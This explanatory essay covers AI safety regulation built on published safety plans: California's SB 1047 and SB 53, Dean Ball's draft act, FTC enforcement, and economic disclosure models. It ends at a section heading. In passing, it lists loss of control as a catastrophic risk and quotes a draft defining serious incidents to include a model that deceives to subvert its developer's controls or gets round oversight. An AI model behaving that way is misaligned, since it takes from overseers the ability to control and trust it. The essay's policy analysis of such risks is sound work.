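# Regulating AI safety through published safety plans and consumer protection law

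## What is disclosure-based AI safety regulation?

Disclosure-based AI safety regulation requires developers of the most capable AI systems to publish what they do about safety, and penalises misleading statements. The state does not set how safe a system must be. The developer chooses the tests, decides which results would count as dangerous and picks the precautions. Officials check that the company has published what the law requires and told the truth. In the United States, that work goes mostly to agencies that already pursue false advertising and other unfair business practices.

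The rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators set thresholds for computing power, spending or revenue, and few firms meet them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten companies in the United States work at the frontier.

### The documents and the risks they cover

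The central document is the safety plan, in which a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds trigger action and what it will do when they are reached. Statutes use names for it such as "frontier AI framework" or "safety and security framework". Developers also publish a model report, which most call a system card or model card, with each major model. It describes the model's test results and safeguards.

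Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides an example of how the two documents fit together. In early 2025 it required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its February report on Claude 3.7, the company said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need those safeguards. In May it announced that it had added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces this sequence through the company's own publications. Outsiders could follow the reasoning from threshold to test to action, but Anthropic itself set the threshold and decided whether the model had reached it.

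In these laws, catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or very large financial loss, though the figures vary by law. Drafters usually have four causes in mind: a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, a model that commits what would be a serious crime if a person did it, and a model that escapes its developer's control. Experts disagree about how near these dangers are. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review, wrote in 2025 that the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was unclear but growing. Some experts expected society-wide harm within months, while others did not expect it for decades. The evidence on hacking has since become stronger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating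 system and browser.

### The enforcers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of its founding statute bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A deceptive practice is, roughly, a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The ban is general, so it covers an AI company's claims about its products. Each state also has its own consumer protection law, enforced by its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

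The FTC has begun to explain how Section 5 applies to AI. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. President Trump had ordered the agency to produce such a statement. In its letter *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), the technology policy think tank TechFreedom urged the agency to take public comment. The same legal idea applies to risks as different as biological weapons: a company can deceive its customers when its product does not match what it has told them, expressly or by implication.

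A general ban of this kind applies only to companies that choose to make statements. To cover companies that stay silent, a legislature can require publication and treat any breach as an unfair or deceptive practice. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* proposed this approach for the FTC.

### Approval, standards and liability

Governments have older ways of dealing with dangerous products, and the case for disclosure depends partly on how much a government must know to use each of them.

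Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has examined the evidence and agreed that the product is safe. The United States regulates aircraft and medicines this way. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed proposal for doing the same with AI. The regulator would authorise a large training run before it starts and write a line-by-line list of requirements during training. The developer could release the model only after experiments had shown that it met every requirement. Officials would therefore have to know in advance what makes a model safe and which experiment would prove that a given model is safe. *Certified Safe* lists both problems among the five major challenges to the scheme, and its urgent recommendations include improving evaluation techniques and starting to define when a model is ready for release.

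Under detailed safety standards, a company doesn't need permission, but it must build to a specification. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of California's building rules, under which a stair can be at most 7.5 inches high and must be at least 10 inches deep. An inspector can check this with a tape measure because others worked out long ago which dimensions are safe, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described standards for the most advanced models as nascent and found no robust, comprehensive set of tests to put them into practice. Two years later, Bommasani and colleagues still called evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc".

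Liability applies only after something goes wrong, when a company must pay if it failed to take reasonable care. The state doesn't have to predict the harm, because judges and juries work out afterwards what happened, whether the model caused it and what a careful developer would have done. This process can take decades. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the largest American tobacco companies did not reach their general settlement with the attorneys general until 1998, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. A judgment that comes decades later is a poor safeguard against a harm that kills thousands of people at once.

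Of the four approaches, disclosure requires the least technical knowledge. Any official can check whether a safety plan is on the company's website and covers the topics the law lists. Checking whether the plan is true takes more work, because someone must compare it with what happened inside the company. Often only employees can do this, so legislators tend to combine publication requirements with whistleblower protections.

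### From voluntary plans to transparency laws

In 2023, much of the American debate over AI regulation was about licences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework based on the same idea. No licensing law followed. Meanwhile, companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic released the first safety plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Last Week in AI Policy, *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models*, 2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft adopted similar documents, but no AI safety statute in the United States required a company to have such a plan or follow it.

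State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and over $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan divide the bill into two main components. One required developers to submit safety plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The other required developers to take reasonable care to avoid those harms and let the attorney general seek damages from developers who caused one by failing to take such care. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

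In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which systems to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to even a large system's most basic functions. He also wanted any solution to rest on empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. He still supported safety plans in principle, writing that "safety protocols must be adopted", and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

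The complaint about size had some merit. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in the same month as the veto, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. The proposals that came next do not resolve the complaint, because they also apply only to the largest developers. Most of them instead dropped the duty of care and the damages that backed it.

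The governor had meanwhile asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to prepare a report on the subject. In the report, published on 17 June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill. They argued for an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies, which know their models best, publish what they know and outsiders check it. Companies had not been this open voluntarily. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about measures to reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues also thought that, without new AI-specific powers, existing regulators might be able to address some of the risks that incident reports bring to light.

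Three weeks later Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out what such a law might contain. The largest developers would publish a safety plan, certify that they were complying with it and issue a system card with each new model. Lying about compliance would become illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported it.

By September 2025 three states were considering bills aimed at the most advanced models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that the bills would impose largely similar transparency duties and whistleblower protections without new substantive rules or liability for harm, though New York's would also have barred releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk. California's bill became law as SB 53 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Supporters valued it largely for making existing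 practices permanent. Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI called for a federal law that would adopt the state rules and then displace them, as summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

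### Why not a new agency?

An attorney general's office has lawyers, investigators and a budget today. A new AI regulator would need a statute and an appropriation before it could hire anyone, and it would then have to write its rules. Anthropic presented disclosure as an interim step for this reason, since agreeing on safety standards and methods of evaluation could take "months to years". The direct cost to companies is also low, at least for those that already publish safety plans. (Anthropic is one of them, so a law on these lines would ask little of it that it was not already doing, while binding any rival that published less.)

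Ball and Ramakrishnan say the government lacks technical experts and regulatory capacity, and warn against spreading what it has over too many models. They think gathering evidence is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. On that view, published plans and test results are useful even when they lead to no enforcement, because legislators can use them to judge whether stricter rules are worth having.

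Another concern is that legislation could lock in immature standards. Anthropic argued that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a rigid government standard would be obsolete almost as soon as it took effect. The history of computing thresholds partly supports this. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, when legislators first wrote those thresholds, the standard view was that about 99% of a model's training computation went into its initial training on text. Within a couple of years, industry observers put the share of later training stages at 10 to 20%, and models had begun to gain ability from computation spent while answering a question, which a training threshold does not count. A company can revise its own safety plan after such a change far more quickly than a legislature can revise a statute.

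These are good arguments for starting with disclosure but weaker ones for stopping there. Fu and Phillips-Robins think transparency is a reasonable first step, but they also note that Congress gave expert agencies a role in regulating other highly technical products. It gradually widened the powers of the Food and Drug Administration, where thousands of scientists now work, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at the plants. A consumer protection lawyer can prove that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run, but judging whether the test was any good requires a different kind of expert.

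The main doubt about disclosure-based regulation is that a truthful plan may still be a bad one. A developer could announce that it will run a single undemanding test before each release, run it, publish the result and release the model, all without deceiving anyone. Similarly, from 1966 American cigarette packs had to carry the true warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in preference to something stronger. They conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that someone independent must verify what companies say.

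Verification alone would not remove the doubt if the verifier only confirms that the company ran its one undemanding test. Customers also cannot be relied on to punish a weak plan. Consumer protection law works best where a well-informed buyer can decline the product, and Bommasani and colleagues note that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. For example, an engineered epidemic could kill people who never used the model that helped to start it.

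Some advocates of disclosure no longer think it is enough. In June 2026, eleven months after its transparency proposal, Anthropic wrote that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". It still wanted developers to publish their plans, but Anthropic (2026) also set out options under which a government agency could fine a company for releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks, or block further releases until the company fixed the problem.

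## Why would penalties for misleading claims make safety plans informative?

A developer may set itself an easy test and report the result truthfully, so any pressure to take more care has to come from the people who read its safety plan. Developers know more about their models' risks than anyone outside. Supporters of disclosure expect a duty to publish to make developers put some of that knowledge in writing, and a penalty for lying to give readers a reason to believe it. They expect customers, employees, investors and officials to then favour the safer developers, which would make safety profitable and lead developers to invest in it.

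The starting point has good support. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier companies' safety practices as "often highly opaque", and other industries show how much more insiders can know than outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues recount that by the late 1960s American energy companies had research linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's scientists later modeled the warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The later steps rest on economic theory that began with the study of used-car markets.

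### Hidden quality

The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, but a buyer usually can't tell. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this difference in knowledge alone can destroy a market. To put dollars on his model, suppose that cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and that each car is worth 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the remaining cars are worth an average of about $560 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

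AI safety has a similar structure. Suppose four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, sell equally useful models. A year's subscription to any of them is worth $100 to a customer, ignoring risk. The expected harm per customer each year (the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do) is $10 at Alder, $60 at Birch, $70 at Cedar and $80 at Dogwood. For now, assume that customers bear all of this harm. They know the four figures but not which company each belongs to, and every company charges as much as customers will pay.

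If nobody publishes anything, customers allow for the average harm of $55 and pay $45 for each product. Alder gets no reward for being by far the safest, and Cedar has little reason to improve. If Cedar took precautions that cut its expected harm by $20, the average would fall by only $5, and all four companies could raise their prices by $5. Cedar would bear the whole cost and collect a quarter of the benefit. Akerlof argued that in any market where buyers judge sellers by an average, the returns to good quality go mostly to the sellers as a group.

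### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose the state punishes lies severely enough for customers to trust any figure a company publishes, but companies may still stay silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples, where the seller knows the number but the buyer does not. If the seller states that there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller who says nothing presumably has an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, the seller does best to give the true number. This holds even when the seller has no competitors.

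Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. The buyer adopts "a strategy of extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything that matters. Economists call this process unravelling. If customers assume that each silent company's harm equals the average for all silent companies, unravelling among the four developers goes as follows.

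| Companies still silent | Average harm among them | Price for a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | $55 | $45 | Alder, which would get $90 |
| Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | $70 | $30 | Birch, which would get $40 |
| Cedar, Dogwood | $75 | $25 | Cedar, which would get $30 |
| Dogwood | $80 | $20 | Nobody |

Birch has no wish to publish at the start, because its true figure would bring it $40 and silence brings $45. It changes its mind once Alder has left the silent group and customers think worse of those who remain. By the end Dogwood's silence is as informative as a published figure. (Customers who follow Grossman's reasoning would get there at once, without waiting for each company to move.)

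If Cedar cuts its expected harm by $20, it can now raise its price by the full $20, so it profits from any precaution that does this for less than $20.

Without a penalty for misleading claims, Dogwood could publish Alder's figure and charge $90, which is $70 more than it could charge if it published its true figure. Cedar and Birch would do the same, customers would stop believing anyone, and the price would return to $45. To deter Dogwood, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed $70 per customer. If regulators catch one liar in ten, the penalty must exceed $700 per customer.

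However, the theory supports only laws against lying. Grossman concluded that laws requiring particular disclosures have no role where disclosure costs nothing. By his reasoning, the existing ban on deceptive practices would already make frontier developers publish all they know. Their low scores in the 2024 transparency index show that they don't. Some of the conditions for his result must therefore not hold in this market, and the case for a duty to publish depends on which ones.

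### Where unravelling stops

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling and calls several of them strong. The four that matter most here are that the company knows its own risk, others can check what it publishes, publishing costs little, and readers understand what its statements and omissions mean.

**The company may not know its own risk.** Suppose customers think there is a one-in-three chance that any developer never ran the relevant tests. A silent company might then be hiding a bad result or have no result. Alder and Birch still publish, so a company hiding a bad result must be Cedar or Dogwood, whose average harm is $75. The best guess for an untested company is $55. The two explanations for silence are equally likely here, so customers assume $65 of harm and pay $35. Cedar would get $30 by publishing and Dogwood $20,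 so both stay silent and the unravelling stops halfway.

A duty to publish makes Cedar and Dogwood reveal what they know, but it can also discourage companies from finding out. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) built their model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* around this problem. A developer that hasn't tested yet could turn out to be like any of the four. Under voluntary disclosure, it would get $90 or $40 by publishing a good result and $35 by hiding a bad one. That averages $50, against $35 if it never tests, so testing is worth $15 per customer. Under a duty to publish, the possible prices are $90, $40, $30 and $20, which average $45. A company that never tests also gets $45, because customers no longer suspect it of hiding anything, so it gains nothing by testing.

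In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, knowledge is still worth something to a company that must publish it, because the company can adjust its price to what it learns. They still find that companies learn less when they must publish, and that either mandatory or voluntary publication can be better for society. A publication requirement would probably discourage AI developers less from tests they would run anyway to improve their products, and more from tests that can only bring bad news, such as tests of whether a model helps with building weapons. Regulators could solve this problem by requiring the tests too if they knew which ones to require, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that they usually do. American rules, for instance, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

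Outsiders may be unable to check the claims in a safety plan. Grossman's result covers statements like the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has defined "best". Similarly, company records can settle whether a developer ran a named test, but they can hardly settle whether its safeguards are "robust". If the four developers can publish only claims that can't be checked, all of them will call their products safe and customers will go back to paying $45.

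Omissions are also hard to detect. Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme assumption. A salesman who has run ten tests and mentions nine has told no direct lie, and no one can catch him without knowing that the tenth test exists.

**Publishing may be expensive.** Suppose it costs $15 per customer. Alder still publishes, because $75 after costs is better than $45. Birch would be left with $25 and can now get $30 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, and neither do Cedar and Dogwood. Writing the document costs a large developer little, but its contents may be valuable to others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers companies' use of their own models, warns that detailed disclosures could expose proprietary workflows to competitors and help adversaries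 evade safeguards. A legal duty to publish overrides the company's reluctance but doesn't remove these risks. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which such a duty produces more disclosure than is good for society if cost is the only reason for silence.

**Customers may misread silence.** If customers treat every silent company as average, however many safer ones have published, silence always brings $45, so only Alder publishes. Experiments suggest that people make this kind of mistake. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information and a receiver then responded. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies get almost no feedback about catastrophic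 risks, because a developer can take bad risks for years before anything happens.

A duty to publish prevents silence, but a long and complicated document can have much the same effect. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complex to make their reports. Senders used complex reports more than half the time, and they profited because receivers systematically misread them. Milgrom considered a more sceptical buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but still learns less than the salesman knows.

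The process may also never start if customers underestimate the risks of the whole industry. If they believe that every product carries an expected harm of $5, they will pay $95. Alder would then lose $5 by publishing its true figure, even though it is the safest of the four. Dranove and Jin use this mechanism to explain why no cigarette manufacturer voluntarily disclosed the long-term dangers of smoking, although some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

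A duty to publish is most useful in this last case, since no company will move first. It also helps when buyers don't know what to ask. Grossman conceded that a house buyer can't list every possible defect, so a law can usefully make the seller reveal the ones he knows about. Similarly, few customers of an AI company could name the tests that bear on biological weapons. But Grossman also thought that broad duties lead sellers to disclose far too much for fear of lawsuits, until buyers can't pick out the facts that matter. This favours a short list of specific questions over a general instruction to reveal everything material.

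### Harm to people who never bought the product

So far, customers have cared about the risk because they bore it themselves. Catastrophic risk falls mostly on other people, and a customer who cancelled a subscription in protest would be about as exposed to it as before. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

Suppose that only $1 in every $40 of expected harm falls on customers. Dogwood's $80 of expected harm then consists of $2 to its customers and $78 to strangers. Even if every plan is complete, truthful and perfectly understood, customers will pay $99.75 for Alder's product and $98 for Dogwood's. The price gap between the safest and most dangerous companies shrinks from $70 to $1.75. If Cedar cuts its expected harm by $20, it can raise its price by only 50 cents, so it will reject a precaution that costs $1 and would save society $20. If publishing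 costs $15 per customer, not even Alder will publish voluntarily.

Some customers care about strangers, but most will still leave it to others to pay extra for a safer product, because the buyer bears the whole extra cost while everyone shares the reduction in risk. This is why Bommasani and colleagues treat the energy industry differently from tobacco. A smoker who learned the truth about cigarettes could protect himself by quitting, but driving less would have done almost nothing to protect a motorist who had read the oil companies' internal climate research.

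### Other readers

Defenders of disclosure can reply that customers were never the main audience for safety plans, which also have readers inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that greater openness can assure board members and safety teams that their company takes safety seriously, and lets outsiders spot failures to comply. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a promised test can report a specific breach, and she may care about it even if it has little effect on sales.

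Insurers and investors respond to money that the developer might lose. If courts made the four developers pay for half of the harm to strangers, an insurer would need to charge Dogwood at least $39 per customer and Alder about $5, assuming it believed their plans. That difference would restore much of the reward for safety. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force, because courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable rather than by what is common. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, it also finds that transparency reduces the liability of responsible companies.

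But insurers and investors pass on only as much pressure as liability law creates. If the courts would not make Dogwood pay strangers for harming them, its insurer has no reason to consider that harm. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns, and its bankruptcy would leave the victims to bear the rest. Most proposals that followed SB 1047 dropped the damages that would have strengthened this pressure.

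Unlike customers, legislators have reason to care about all $80 of Dogwood's expected harm, because the strangers are their voters. A plan that reveals this harm could persuade them to set standards or require approval before release, so it can be useful to a government even if customers ignore it. Until legislators act, though, such plans will make developers more careful only if developers expect legislators to read and act on them.

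## What would a law built this way say?

Dean Ball's ten-section draft Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act relies almost entirely on publication. Ball, a policy analyst, wrote it in autumn 2025, soon after working for five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. The draft would require large developers to publish two kinds of document and have the FTC enforce the law. In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to impose certain rules on AI developers.

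### Who would have to publish

A developer would need a safety plan once it and its affiliates had spent $1 billion on AI research and development within 36 months. Ball counts spending on data, staff and contractors but not general overheads.

The other document is a behaviour specification, in which a developer explains how it wants its model to behave. It would list the rules that no customer can override, give the order of priority when instructions conflict, and describe how the developer uses the document in training. An annex would cover children, including how the company checks ages, what controls parents get and what tests it has run. This duty would apply to anyone who develops a language model mainly for children, and to any developer with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States if minors might foreseeably use its products.

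In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay that introduced the draft, Ball explains the two thresholds with two companies. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users to trigger the second duty but is unlikely to spend enough on research to trigger the first. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and intends to release nothing until it has built a "superintelligence", so it has no public product whose behaviour it could describe. The public still has an obvious interest in how it handles catastrophic risk.

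Take an invented developer, Elm, which spent $300 million on AI research three years ago, $500 million the year after and $600 million last year. It has 10 million monthly users. With a total of $1.4 billion, Elm must publish a safety plan, but it has too few users to need a behaviour specification. (In his essay Ball describes the test as annual spending, and Elm would escape a threshold of $1 billion a year. The draft itself uses the three-year total.)

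### What the safety plan would contain

Elm's plan would have to deal with the usual four causes of catastrophic risk, from weapons of mass destruction to loss of control, wherever one of these could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It would have to describe:

- the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, how Elm measures them, and what it will do when a model reaches one
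- the tests Elm runs for misuse, malfunction and loss of control, and the limits of those tests
- the precautions it will take, such as restricting access, and how well they must work before it goes ahead
- the conditions under which it will stop training a model or withhold it from release
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- how it will respond to serious incidents, whom it will tell and how quickly, and whether it can shut the model down
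- how it handles risks from its own internal use of its models, including models that get round oversight
- who is responsible for what, how Elm keeps testing separate from product work, and how the board stays informed.

Most of these duties only require Elm to describe what it has chosen to do. For example, it must explain when it will use outside testers, but it doesn't have to use any. The draft's definition of a serious incident is fairly broad and includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls outside a test. Elm must publish its own commitments about reporting, but no clause separately requires it to report such an incident to anyone.

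Elm could black out parts of the plan, or move them to a confidential annex, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the public version, Elm would have to describe what kind of material is missing and justify leaving it out. It would also have to keep the full text for five years, but wouldn't have to send it to the government. An investigator could later demand the full text and compare the two versions. That might stop Elm from passing off an embarrassing test result as a trade secret, if it thought an investigation was likely.

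Companies above the spending threshold when the law took effect would have 180 days to publish a safety plan. A company that crossed it later would have 120 days from the date its audited accounts first showed the spending. Another clause would excuse "de minimis or technical defects" if the developer has substantially complied in good faith and corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. This would not excuse a missing plan, though it would probably cover a broken link.

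### Enforcement through the FTC

Section 8 makes any breach of the disclosure requirements an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act. The FTC would not need to show that a missing plan had misled any customers. It could seek court orders and civil penalties, although the general rules on when the FTC can collect penalties would still matter.

The FTC could also write rules on how to count users, how to format the documents, and when a modified model needs new tests and precautions. The power over modified models comes closest to regulating safety itself, but under the draft all the rules must serve the purposes of the disclosure requirements. The FTC would have to consult the Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, when writing them. Commerce could publish voluntary guidance on tests and safeguards and set up a scheme to recognise qualified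 outside evaluators. The FTC could then give the guidance legal force by incorporating it into its rules.

Companies may not welcome the FTC in this role. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the agency, said of a different transparency bill that companies might be wary of FTC rulemaking while the agency faces criticism that it has become politicised (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*).

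### No plan, a false plan and a weak plan

If Elm publishes nothing, it has made no claim that could be false. But under Ball's draft, the FTC would need only Elm's accounts and website to show a violation.

Elm's best defence would rely on a drafting flaw. Section 8 penalises only breaches of the disclosure section, but the explicit order that a developer "shall publish" its safety plan is in the section on deadlines. The disclosure section does say that the plan "shall be public", and a court would probably accept that as enough, since otherwise the law's central duty would carry no penalty. Congress could remove the doubt by moving the "shall publish" sentence to the disclosure section.

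Now suppose Elm publishes a plan that covers every topic on the list. It promises that before each model is released, outside biologists will test whether it can help someone make biological weapons. A competitor then announces a new product, and Elm releases its next model without the test.

The draft doesn't require a developer to follow its plan, and it doesn't separately ban misleading statements. Anthropic's 2025 proposal did ban lying about compliance. The FTC could try to argue that the draft's existing text implies a duty of truthfulness. The plan must describe the precautions that Elm "will use", and a list of precautions Elm never meant to use arguably doesn't meet that requirement. This argument is decent if the promise was false from the start, but weaker if Elm meant it at the time and changed its mind under pressure.

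Otherwise the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which already applies to Elm. The agency would need to prove that the promise was deceptive, and Elm could reply that its customers never read the plan or would have subscribed anyway. The draft would still have helped, because without a duty to publish, Elm might never have made a promise specific enough to break.

Elm could also delete the promise the day before the release. The draft requires developers to update a behaviour specification at least once a year, publish an archive of earlier versions, and give a reason for each important change, but it has no such rules for safety plans. A duty to follow the plan would be simple to add, though it would give companies a reason to promise less.

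Ball later took up part of this problem. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026, he asked how anyone could know that developers really follow their plans, and concluded that a static document "is not enough". He now wants independent auditors to check. (In the same essay he disclosed that he would soon be working for OpenAI, one of the companies they would audit.)

In the last case, Elm follows its safety plan, but the plan is weak. Its only test for biological risk is a multiple-choice quiz, it treats only a perfect score as dangerous, and it will halt a release if its chief executive thinks that wise. Since the plan must describe the limits of its tests, Elm would have to admit that a quiz shows little about whether its model could help someone make a weapon in practice. An FTC lawyer might also argue that a quiz is not one of the "domain-appropriate evaluations"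 the draft requires. If that argument failed, Elm would have fully complied, because the draft sets no minimum for thresholds or precautions.

Something similar has happened under California's law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) writes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a "barebones framework" that covers its practices in cursory and general terms. He sees no realistic way to make xAI publish more under that law, whereas a 2026 federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. Ball's detailed list would make it harder to comply with a vague document, since a developer would have to state its thresholds and how it measures them, but those thresholds could still be as lax as Elm's.

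### Ball's reasons

Ball accepts that developers would set their own standards, and in his 2026 essay he argues that the leading developers are currently best placed to write good ones. In his 2025 essay he argues that frontier models can already give meaningful help with hacking and synthetic biology, but that nobody knows when or how far the danger will materialise. He thinks this justifies modest action, and that detailed government rules on precautions would probably cause more problems than they solve. He also worries about early mistakes that later governments can't undo, and told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency".

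When harm occurs, Ball relies on the common law, the judge-made rules that already let injured people sue a careless company. In his draft, he asks courts to consider how the developer distributed the model and who actually controlled the system at the time. The draft creates no new right to sue and no presumption for either side. If Elm's quiz missed a danger and people died, their families could still sue for negligence and use the plan as evidence.

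Fathom, an organisation with which Ball is affiliated, has warned that under this approach jurors without technical training might have to decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new. Ball does not think lawsuits are enough for the worst cases. In the podcast interview, he mocked the idea that victims of an engineered pandemic could take comfort in suing the terrorists. He said AI companies still have a responsibility to reduce risks that people have already discussed at length.

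### The bargain with the states

In exchange for the publication duties, Ball's proposal would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The restriction covers only rules on how developers build, test or release models, so a state could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI. It would expire automatically, but the federal publication duties would stay in force.

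Disclosure is on the list, so the draft would probably suspend state laws that require safety plans. A reply to readers on Hyperdimensional, apparently written by Ball, defends this by arguing that developers would otherwise face conflicting demands. It also warns that a disclosure law can become an instruction, citing some climate laws that in effect asked companies how much fossil fuel energy they had replaced with solar power that year.

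The draft does preserve "laws of general applicability", including consumer protection law, as long as they place no obligations on developers about training, evaluation or release. A state attorney general could sue Elm over its false plan for breaking its promise to test, and Elm would answer that making it keep the promise amounts to an obligation about evaluation. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means and expects courts to reach different conclusions. The draft therefore depends on ordinary deception law to punish false plans but leaves some doubt about whether states could use it.

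State attorneys general have argued that they need narrowly tailored new laws to complement existing general laws. They said so in a letter opposing a broader ban on state AI laws, reported in Mondaq's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. Their recent concerns included chatbots that talk to children.

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) is a more sympathetic critic and thinks Ball strikes roughly the right balance. He objects that "mental health" would cover many harmless or useful state laws, when Ball probably meant only those on AI therapy. He also thinks three years may be too long and suggests two. For comparison, OpenAI had not released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

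Bullock argues that Congress should displace state law only where it has settled on a federal policy. In 1978, for example, Congress decided to leave airlines' "rates, routes, or services" to competition and barred states from regulating them, but it left alone state laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning. By this principle, Ball's treatment of disclosure is fair, since a federal duty would replace the state ones. His treatment of pricing and discrimination is harder to defend, because the draft contains no federal rule on either and Ball does not claim that the country has decided against having one. He concedes that it is hard to know which state laws to displace before anyone knows what policy they want, but he considers it an enormous risk to let states keep legislating in the meantime.

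## When is a statement about AI safety legally deceptive?

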